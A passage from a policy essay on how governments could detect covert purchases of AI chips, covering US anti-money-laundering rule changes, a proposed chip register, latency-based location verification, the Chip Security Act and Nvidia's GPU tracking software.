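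Two months later, FinCEN and the banking regulators told banks they need not document a decision not to file a SAR. In April 2026 FinCEN (2026) proposed letting banks shift resources from low-risk customers to high-risk ones. Under the proposal, once a bank had properly set up its anti-money-laundering programme, regulators could take certain actions against it only for the most serious failures in running the programme, and would have to consult FinCEN first. The government would defer to a bank's reasonable judgement of its risks, according to Mondaq's *Modernizing BSA/AML Compliance*.

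Under this proposal, banks would have less to fear from regulators, so they would have less reason to drop an unusual GPU buyer as a customer. But they would also have less reason to follow up an alert about that buyer, unless FinCEN named AI hardware as a priority.

Several other changes affect places where a covert buyer's money might pass:

| Change | Likely effect on detecting compute purchases |
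|---|---|
| FinCEN delayed the SAR duty for investment advisers until January 2028 | Advisers to private funds that finance a buyer need not report suspicions yet |
| In November 2026 it proposed ending repeat ownership checks when an existing customer opens another account | A bank loses one chance to notice that a company has changed hands |
| In October 2026 it dropped proposed rules on cryptocurrency mixers and privately held wallets | Tracing anonymous GPU rentals stays difficult |
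| In November 2026 it withdrew a plan to collect more information on small cross-border transfers | Almost none, because server payments are far above the old threshold |

The delay for advisers appears in FinCEN's official text of the April proposal. Sanneh (2026) reported in September that new rules on ownership checks were coming, in *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*. The resulting proposal covers 14,554 institutions and about 5.46 million account openings a year, according to Gayed (2026) in *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times*. Pape (2026) reported the cryptocurrency decision in *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware*, and Keely (2026) reported the withdrawal of the transfer plan in *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

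Some of the proposed cuts to reporting would not hurt detection of AI hardware purchases. Banks must generally file a SAR on suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more. Doubling that threshold and the one for cash reports would have reduced SARs by 21% and cash reports by 65% in 2018, according to FinCEN analysis that GAO cites. A single H100 server costs about $281,000, so analysts would lose many small reports but almost none about AI hardware. Police would object for other reasons, as an estimated 76% of law enforcement agencies told GAO that a higher cash threshold would hurt their work.

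The government has also added reporting duties for problems it considers important. In January 2026, as part of a campaign against benefits fraud, FinCEN ordered banks and money transmitters in two Minnesota counties to report certain transactions of $3,000 or more (Caballero, Connor and colleagues, *Recent FinCEN Actions Signal Trump Administration's Focus on Escalating AML Enforcement*, 2026). The Treasury could issue the same kind of order for payments to AI server distributors.

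### Putting the duty on chip makers and sellers

Governments could instead put most of the work on the companies that design AI chips and build or distribute the servers. There are far fewer of them than banks, and they know what they are selling. They already receive official red flags to look for when checking customers, but the 2025 guidance is not binding. A salesperson who questions a customer too closely may also lose a $281,000 sale.

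A compulsory chip register would leave less to the seller's judgement. It would record each chip's serial number, owner and location, and owners would have to update it when they sold or moved the chip. At an invented price of $10 a chip, registering the roughly 20 million frontier chips that Epoch AI counted would cost $200 million. By comparison, the 19 banks in the 2018 survey were spending about $2.4 billion on anti-money-laundering compliance. The register would still need inspectors, because an owner could move a chip without updating its address.

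Location verification could catch some of those moves. In one version, a trusted server sends a chip a signed question and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within ten milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. That rules out China, whose southern tip is about 1,900 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, because the network may just be slow.

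The Chip Security Act would require some form of verification for advanced chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, and in early December it was awaiting final passage as part of the annual defence bill. Eastland reports that it directs the Commerce Department to require a mechanism for tracking location or monitoring inventory. Chip makers would also have to pass on credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. This resembles a bank's duty to file SARs, except that the chip maker knows what the goods are.

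The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia representatives privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment, but its later actions support Foster's account. On 30 November it announced that specialised cloud companies outside the United States would have to install Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying the identity and location of GPUs.

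That software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. This is only about 0.5% of Epoch AI's count, and Nvidia has announced no penalties for customers who refuse. Before the announcement, Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software runs on H100-generation chips, but only the two later generations can prove cryptographically that their hardware is genuine. It also reports that a chip's location does not reveal who is using it.

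The bill would also allow weaker methods. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the March text would accept "periodic" audits of a customer's site and gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound, because owners who know when auditors are coming have time to prepare, as the Supermicro defendants allegedly did with their dummy servers.

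Under a ban, the Act would also not cover chips that stay in the United States. Chinese-made chips would need their own register, run by China or a treaty body. A covert operator could disconnect its chips from the internet, but if every chip had to report regularly, a missing report would be a red flag.

### Why keep banks involved

Seller-side checks depend on companies that profit from the sale. A bank earns only a small fee on a $10 million wire, so it loses much less than the distributor if an awkward question ends the sale. It may also know what the distributor cannot, such as where the buyer's money came from and whether the buyer has ever paid for electricity. Chips that companies bought before a register existed may appear only in old payment records and invoices.

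Banks can supply much of this information without any new red flag. In 2025 FinCEN sent 1,065 requests under section 314(a), naming 6,883 people and companies. Banks and other institutions returned 64,259 matches, about nine per name. If a new law extended section 314(a) to prohibited training, the same process could easily handle the names of ten suspicious buyers reported by chip sellers.

A narrow reporting duty could then cover the buyers whom sellers miss or choose not to report. Governments would give banks an official list of AI server sellers, so banks would not have to guess what a payment was for. Banks would report payments above $1 million to those sellers from companies that were not on the chip register, and the law would protect a bank that reported a customer and kept the account open. US investigators can already ask a bank in writing to keep a suspect's account open so that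 they can monitor it. For a covert cluster, keeping the account open would make sense only until investigators had found the building that housed it.
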